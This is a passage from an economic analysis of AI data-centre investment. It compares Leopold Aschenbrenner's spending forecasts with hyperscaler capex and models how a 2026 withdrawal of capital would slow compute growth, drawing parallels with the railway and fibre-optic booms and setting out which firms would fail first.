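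In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early investor's version of the labour-income argument. In "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that automating even a fraction of white-collar jobs would pay for a trillion-dollar cluster, and forecast that AI investment could exceed $1 trillion a year by 2027. The table compares his figures with the capex that Wachter and Wachter collected for 2024 to 2027. For later years, it uses the analysts' forecasts from Vanguard cited earlier.

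| Year | Aschenbrenner, AI investment worldwide | Five hyperscalers, all capex |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $150B | $226B |
| 2026 | about $500B | $755B, forecast |
| 2027 | over $1T | $1.09T, estimate |
| 2028 | about $2T | $1.2T, forecast |
| 2030 | about $8T | $1.2T, forecast |

His forecast for 2027 looks close to right. The five companies' AI capex for 2027 comes to about $935 billion, excluding about $155 billion of ordinary spending. Spending by neoclouds, SpaceX and Chinese companies would probably take the total past $1 trillion. The 2027 figure is an estimate because none of the five had given formal guidance for that year when Wachter and Wachter wrote.

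The revenue arrived more slowly than he expected. He thought a company such as Google or Microsoft might reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by about mid-2026, and that this would persuade the others to spend more. OpenAI and Anthropic reached that pace only in the third quarter, and only combined. The spending still came on time, so investors have evidently been willing to pay for AI well before it earns the money back. But they have paid about 1% of world GDP a year, a small fraction of what GATE's planner would spend.

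Aschenbrenner expects investment to double every year from 2028, while analysts expect it to stay almost flat. Analysts have had to raise their forecasts repeatedly, so their $1.2 trillion may well prove too low. Aschenbrenner points to earlier booms as evidence that an economy can raise such sums. British railway investment over the 1840s totaled about 40% of one year's GDP, equivalent to some $11 trillion in the United States today. His forecast of $8 trillion for 2030 would mean investing most of that amount in a single year.

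He was also too optimistic about single clusters. He expected the largest one in 2028 to use about 10 GW and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but Microsoft's site in Wisconsin and OpenAI's in New Mexico are each due to have roughly a quarter of that power. The model cluster is about their size, and it does not depend on investment continuing to double.

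## Testing the plan against a withdrawal of capital

Investors must keep funding the model cluster for about two years while it earns nothing, though AI investment does not have to keep doubling. In the autumn of 2026, many investors became reluctant to put money into AI. AI stocks fell sharply, some companies postponed their stock-market listings, and developers delayed or cancelled data centres worth tens of billions of dollars. Lack of money caused only some of those delays, so a lender has to look at the cause of each one.

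### Telling a shortage of money from a shortage of power

Capital is the limit when a project that is ready to build cannot borrow at an interest rate its rent will cover. Suppose a company has a site, power and a customer for $10 billion of chips, and the customer's rent will leave $2.6 billion a year for five years after running costs. If the company borrows the whole sum and repays it over those five years, it can afford an interest rate of about 9.4%. It would buy the chips at 7%, when equal annual loan payments are $2.4 billion, but not at 11%, when they are $2.7 billion, even though nothing else has changed.

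When a company has the money but cannot spend it, the limit is physical supply. Microsoft planned $50 billion of capex and finance leases for the third quarter of 2026 but spent $45.2 billion. udn's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed the shortfall on late deliveries by companies that rent it AI chips. Microsoft kept its overall plan, and some of the late capacity will arrive in the first half of 2027.

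Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, two of those suppliers, fell about 5% after the announcement. A supplier may be late because it is waiting for electricity or because it is having trouble raising money. Microsoft could therefore run short of physical capacity because a neocloud can't raise enough capital.

| What to check | If money is short | If chips, buildings or power are short |
|---|---|---|
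| Spending plans | companies cut them | companies keep them but fall behind |
| Ready projects with a good tenant | cannot borrow at a rate their rent covers | can borrow, then have to wait |
| Waiting time for new chips | shrinks | grows |
| Rent on chips already in use | rises if demand holds up | rises |

High rents don't indicate which of the two shortages is present, because either one keeps new chips out of service. Falling rents suggest instead that customers want less computing than owners have built.

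A shortage of electricity can also lead to a shortage of capital. Project Jupiter, the New Mexico site Oracle is leasing for OpenAI, first had trouble with electricity. Mint's *Analysis-Oracle, Blue Owl project delay sends ripples through AI financing, sources say* reports that Oracle's force majeure notice then affected talks about financing other data centres, including SB Energy's campus for OpenAI in Ohio. SB Energy postponed its IPO the same week. A source told Reuters that Jupiter would be a year late, although Oracle says the schedule has not changed.

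Most of the cancellations reported so far seem to have physical or political causes. In April 2026, months before the sell-off, TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* cited a Bloomberg estimate that a third to a half of the US data centres planned for that year would be late or never built. Only 5 GW of the planned 12 to 16 GW was under construction. Developers were short of components and power, and many faced local opposition. The research firm Data Center Watch counted 75 disrupted projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter. In the second quarter, it counted at least 45 projects, worth $68 billion, that faced community opposition.

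*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the planned investment halted in the third quarter at $64 billion. That quarter ended before AI stocks began to fall, so the sell-off cannot explain the figure. Separately, the Financial Times, as relayed by inews24, counted at least 47 large US projects that had been delayed, withdrawn or refused permission in 2026 by mid-October.

A clearer case of scarce capital is a $4 billion data centre in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, whose main tenant is CoreWeave. The project's backer, Blue Owl, struggled to find other lenders to share the financing.

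A developer that pauses training because it thinks a model is unsafe may leave money unspent or chips idle. A lender should not count this pause as a shortage of capital or electricity, because cheaper loans or more electricity would not end it. The pause can still reduce the developer's income.

### How far the sell-off has gone

The Nasdaq composite, a US share index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta then lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their third-quarter results, Finance.ua reports. About half a trillion dollars of that came from a 13% fall in Alphabet's shares. By 2 November the Nasdaq was nearly 8% below its record, according to The Standard's *ECB flags AI valuations, bond stress and fund losses as main risks* (2026).

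*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Korea Times, 2026) reports that shares in the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia fell 15% and 9% on 5 November, the week Democrats won the midterm elections and investors expected tighter rules on data centres. The bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity the United States is expected to add in 2028, when the model cluster might be due to open. Politics would have caused that physical shortage, but lenders would probably respond by charging more to finance unfinished projects.

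Prices kept falling, and on 25 November the Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies, was briefly 20% below its record, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). Alphabet was about 35% below its mid-year price, and an index of chipmakers had lost more than 43% since June. But The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reports that on 4 December the chip index was still 32% higher than at the start of the year. Some of the fall also had little to do with the finances of data centres, because inflation, new tariffs and a delay to Nvidia's quarterly accounts hurt share prices too.

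A company whose shares have fallen 35% has to sell about 54% more shares to raise the same sum. Alphabet can tolerate this because it can raise tens of billions of dollars by selling a small stake. It matters more to OpenAI, which was still trying to complete its reduced funding round.

OpenAI's revenue may be the most worrying news of the autumn. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal target. OpenAI had given investors about the same figure for the end of September. If it calculated both the same way, its revenue hardly grew in two months. At that rate it would bring in about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, almost exactly what it needs to reach its 2026 forecast of $35 billion. But it would have to return to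 rapid growth to reach its 2027 forecast, which is three times as high.

The hyperscalers do not appear to have cut their plans for 2027. Alphabet repeated in late October that its capital spending would rise significantly, and Microsoft expects its own to accelerate in the first half of the year. The credit-rating agency Moody's expected the six largest US technology companies to spend around $1 trillion on AI in 2027.

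SpaceX plans to increase its investment from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua. The 2027 figure is nearly five times the company's annualised third-quarter revenue, so SpaceX depends far more on investors than Alphabet or Microsoft does. A cut to that plan would probably be an early sign that capital is becoming scarce.

### What central banks are worried about

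The European Central Bank (ECB) warned in November that AI companies' share prices depend on "ambitious earnings expectations". The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports the ECB's concern that losses could spread from shares to bonds, because companies now borrow so much to build data centres. The ECB expects euro-area banks to cope with a shock, but worries more about investment funds and other lenders outside the banking system.

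The ECB estimated that technology companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in mid-2026 (Realtid, *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*). Alphabet's purchase commitments, guarantees and leases that had not started added up to about $1.15 trillion at the end of September. The ECB also found that companies' debts last longer than many of the chips bought with the borrowed money. It compared the rapid move to borrowing with the dot-com and US mortgage booms, but did not call AI a bubble.

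ECB staff also expect US IPOs to raise about $212 billion in 2026, up from $44 billion in 2025. SpaceX and Anthropic account for most of the 2026 total. The staff note that waves of IPOs have often come near the top of the market.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that this makes trouble in one market more likely to spread to another. So far, the Bank has seen only limited spillovers between markets, and the British financial system has held up. Both central banks are describing how losses could spread if investors withdrew, and neither claims that losses have already spread.

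### Three years of slower spending

Even a large cut in spending would not shrink the world's supply of AI computing, because the chips already installed would keep working. To see how much growth would slow, suppose installed compute has been growing 2.3-fold a year, a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, and owners retire no chips.

If today's installed compute is 1, it was 1/2.3, or 0.435, a year ago. Last year's spending therefore added 0.565. The same spending adds 1.3 times as much next year, 1.69 times as much the year after, and 2.2 times as much in the third year:

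installed compute after three years = 1 + 0.565 × f × (1.3 + 1.3² + 1.3³)

Here f is each year's spending as a share of the previous year's. It is 1 if spending stays flat and 0.5 if it halves. If the trend continues, compute grows by a factor of 2.3 × 2.3 × 2.3, or about 12.

| Yearly spending | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows on trend | 2.3× | 5.3× | 12.2× | $10.4T |
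| Stays flat | 1.7× | 2.7× | 3.9× | $3.0T |
| Halves | 1.4× | 1.8× | 2.5× | $1.5T |

(All arithmetic. The last column assumes the world spent $1 trillion in the year before.)

To stay on trend, spending has to grow 77% a year, close to the 70% a year at which hyperscaler capex has been growing. By the third year the world would be spending $5.5 trillion, about 5% of its GDP. Growth would fall below the trend even without a panic if investors increased their spending more slowly.

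Analysts already expect the five hyperscalers' capex to rise by about 40% in 2027 and then stay nearly level, according to forecasts collected by Vanguard. If everyone else's spending followed the same path, installed compute would grow about 5.3-fold in the three years to the end of 2029, less than half as much as it would if the trend continued.

Changing the assumptions affects the lower cases only modestly. If owners retired every chip after four years, growth would be 3.5-fold in the flat case and about twofold in the halved case. A downturn would probably lower chip prices too. If chipmakers cut prices by 30%, halved spending would still buy enough chips for 3.1-fold growth.

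A $100 billion cluster remains possible in all three cases. Its average cost of $50 billion a year is 5% of world spending in the flat case and 10% in the halved case. But a company that builds one while its total budget shrinks has to cancel something else.

### Protecting the largest training run

A developer could keep increasing its largest training run for a while by giving it a bigger share of the chips it has. Suppose the run takes 20% of the developer's computing, about what the model cluster would take of OpenAI's planned 2027 capacity, and the developer wants to make it 4.5 times larger each year. If the developer's total computing grows at the same rate as the world's:

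| Yearly spending | Run takes half the developer's computing after | Run takes all of it after |
|---|---|---|
| Grows on trend | 1.4 years | 2.4 years |
| Stays flat | 1.0 year | 1.6 years |
| Halves | 0.8 years | 1.4 years |

(All arithmetic, assuming that new chips arrive evenly through the year.)

The flat case causes surprisingly little trouble in the first year. The developer's computing grows from 1 to 1.73, and the run grows from 0.2 to 0.9. That leaves 0.83 for users and experiments, slightly more than the 0.8 at the start. Six months later, only 0.3 is left. The developer would have to turn away customers just when investors wanted to see more revenue, so it would probably stop enlarging the run well before it took all the chips.

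The table is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that a developer could do this for one or two years. After that, a run could grow only as fast as the developer's total computing, which grows about 1.5-fold in the third year of the flat case. Model releases are therefore a late sign of a capital shortage. A developer could keep releasing larger models for more than a year after its funding stopped growing, while quietly cutting experiments.

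A strong developer might hold out longer by taking over capacity that weaker rivals can no longer pay for.

### Railways and fibre-optic cables

Earlier building booms ended with investors losing money on assets that other people went on using. In the British railway mania of the 1840s, companies sold shares for a small deposit and later required shareholders to pay the rest. Share prices peaked in 1845, but construction peaked about two years later because shareholders still owed those payments. Companies never built roughly a third of the lines that Parliament authorised at the height of the mania, but many of the others became part of the national network.

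Today's purchase commitments work somewhat like those calls. Alphabet would have to keep paying for much of what it has ordered even if its share price fell by half. A fall in AI stocks could therefore take a year or two to reduce the number of data centres opening.

The Northern Pacific, an American railway, is a closer parallel to a half-built cluster. The bank Jay Cooke & Company failed in 1873 after it could not sell enough of the railway's bonds, and the railway went bankrupt in 1875. New backers finished the line to the Pacific in 1883. Unlike the railway's route, a cluster's chips would no longer be useful after a ten-year delay.

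In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. The most expensive projects, at Global Crossing and Level 3, cost about $10 billion to $14 billion each ($19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars). The model cluster would cost roughly four to five times as much after adjusting for inflation. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their equipment and lost some of it when those customers failed. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July. Singapore's ST Telemedia later bought more than 60% of Global Crossing for $250 million. Much of the fibre lay unused for years before traffic caught up.

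The model cluster would leave less behind than the fibre build-out did. Its $35 billion of buildings and power equipment could be used once demand recovered, much as the fibre was, but its $65 billion of servers and networking would lose most of their value within a few years whether or not anyone used them. Lenders therefore have a strong reason to insist on quick repayment of chip loans, as Saturn's lenders did.

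The railway and telecom companies also had weaker finances than today's largest AI investors. S&P Global found in September that the AI build-out did not yet have the kind of financing that made the dot-com boom fragile. Large US companies started the AI boom with unusually large reserves. In 2021 their cash was 3.3 times their yearly capex, about three times the ratio at the dot-com peak.

S&P Global divides investment cycles into four phases: build, stretch, overshoot and digest. Overshoot begins when the next investment no longer earns more than it costs to finance. S&P thinks the main risk is that companies will replace cash with debt before the returns have arrived. This shift is under way, since Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

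### Who fails first

Companies with unfinished buildings and no other income are the most exposed, because they earn no rent yet and need lenders or shareholders to keep funding them. Since the summer, investors have charged these projects and the neoclouds much more, while spreads for the four strongest hyperscalers have barely moved. But the cost of insuring Alphabet's debt against default reached a record in late November, as it did for Oracle, SpaceX and CoreWeave, according to Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*.

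Suppose investors withdraw a year into the model cluster's construction. The owner has spent $17.5 billion on buildings and power, has not yet paid for any servers, and can sell the site for only half of what it spent. Using the weak tenant's terms from earlier, lenders had agreed to provide 70% of the buildings' cost. Their losses depend on whose money the owner spent first:

| Money spent so far | Shareholders lose | Lenders lose |
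|---|---|---|
| Equity first: $10.5B equity, $7.0B debt | $8.75B | nothing |
| Both together: $5.25B equity, $12.25B debt | $5.25B | $3.5B |

(All arithmetic.)

The site loses the same amount in both rows, but lenders are much safer if shareholders have to put in all their money first. A parent company that has guaranteed the project's completion has to provide the missing money. Chip suppliers would lose an order of up to $65 billion, less any deposits or cancellation fees.

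Contracts can make a funding problem worse. Anthropic can leave its $45 billion agreement with the British neocloud Nscale if Nscale delivers its West Virginia site late, which could happen if Nscale cannot raise the money to build it. Lenders will hesitate to fund the site if they think Anthropic might leave, and that makes a late delivery more likely.

Developers of half-built sites would probably fail first, followed by neoclouds with expensive debt as their loans came due. Loss-making AI laboratories would be next, and their failure would hurt Oracle, which has long leases to pay and relies heavily on OpenAI. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could cut spending and rely on income from their older businesses. This order could change if a single large tenant failed suddenly.

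Those four companies would also be the most likely buyers, along with investment funds willing to wait and any laboratory that still had cash. Some industry executives expect the number of neoclouds to fall from hundreds to between seven and ten. Finished sites with power would attract the most interest, because a buyer could start earning from them at once.

A company that bought the model cluster in working order for half its original cost would have an annual capital charge of about $8.4 billion instead of $16.9 billion, so it could lower its prices and still make a profit. Owners who had paid full price would have to match those prices or lose customers, and some of them might fail as a result. Users would benefit from cheaper computing, but lenders would have less reason to finance a new cluster until the discounted ones were full.

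### Whether growth will slow

Epoch AI's essay on lead times, the delays between planning a project and using it, argues that growth in computing could slow even without a financial crisis. If investors wait for returns before funding the next round, longer lead times slow that growth. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, while building a new chip factory takes four or five years. The essay estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing adds about a year to the lead time. At the essay's assumed growth rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that until about 2035.

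The essay acknowledges that builders can shorten the wait, as xAI did with Colossus 1, and that better tests of AI models might show investors sooner whether a project is working. So far its warning looks premature. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in 2025, from about 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW by its own figures, faster than the essay assumed. Investors were willing to fund the next round of data centres before the last one had paid off. The essay's argument about lead times may still prove right for $100 billion clusters, which few companies have tried to build.

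Over a longer period, growth in spending and improvements in chips together limit how fast installed compute can grow. If spending growth settled at 10% a year and chips kept improving 1.3-fold a year, compute would grow about 1.4-fold a year. A 12-fold increase would then take about seven years, rather than the three it takes on trend.

Economists disagreed about what the events of the autumn meant. Wolf von Rotberg of the bank J. Safra Sarasin, quoted in NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data*, thinks the build-out may slow because financing costs more and AI revenue is lagging. Joseph Brusuelas of the accounting firm RSM sees the AI bubble deflating but not bursting. Sean McDevitt of the consultancy Arthur D. Little told Reuters in September that demand still appeared very strong and that lenders were mainly worried about how a deal divides the risk.

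If McDevitt is right, lenders and builders can solve much of the problem with better contracts and more equity, and construction should continue at a somewhat higher cost. The report of flat revenue at OpenAI is harder to reconcile with his view, because no contract can remove the risk of a tenant whose income has stopped growing. But the flat revenue could also mean that OpenAI's users have moved to Anthropic. Strong fourth-quarter revenue growth at Anthropic would suggest competition between the laboratories, while a slowdown there too would give lenders good reason to expect the flat case or worse.
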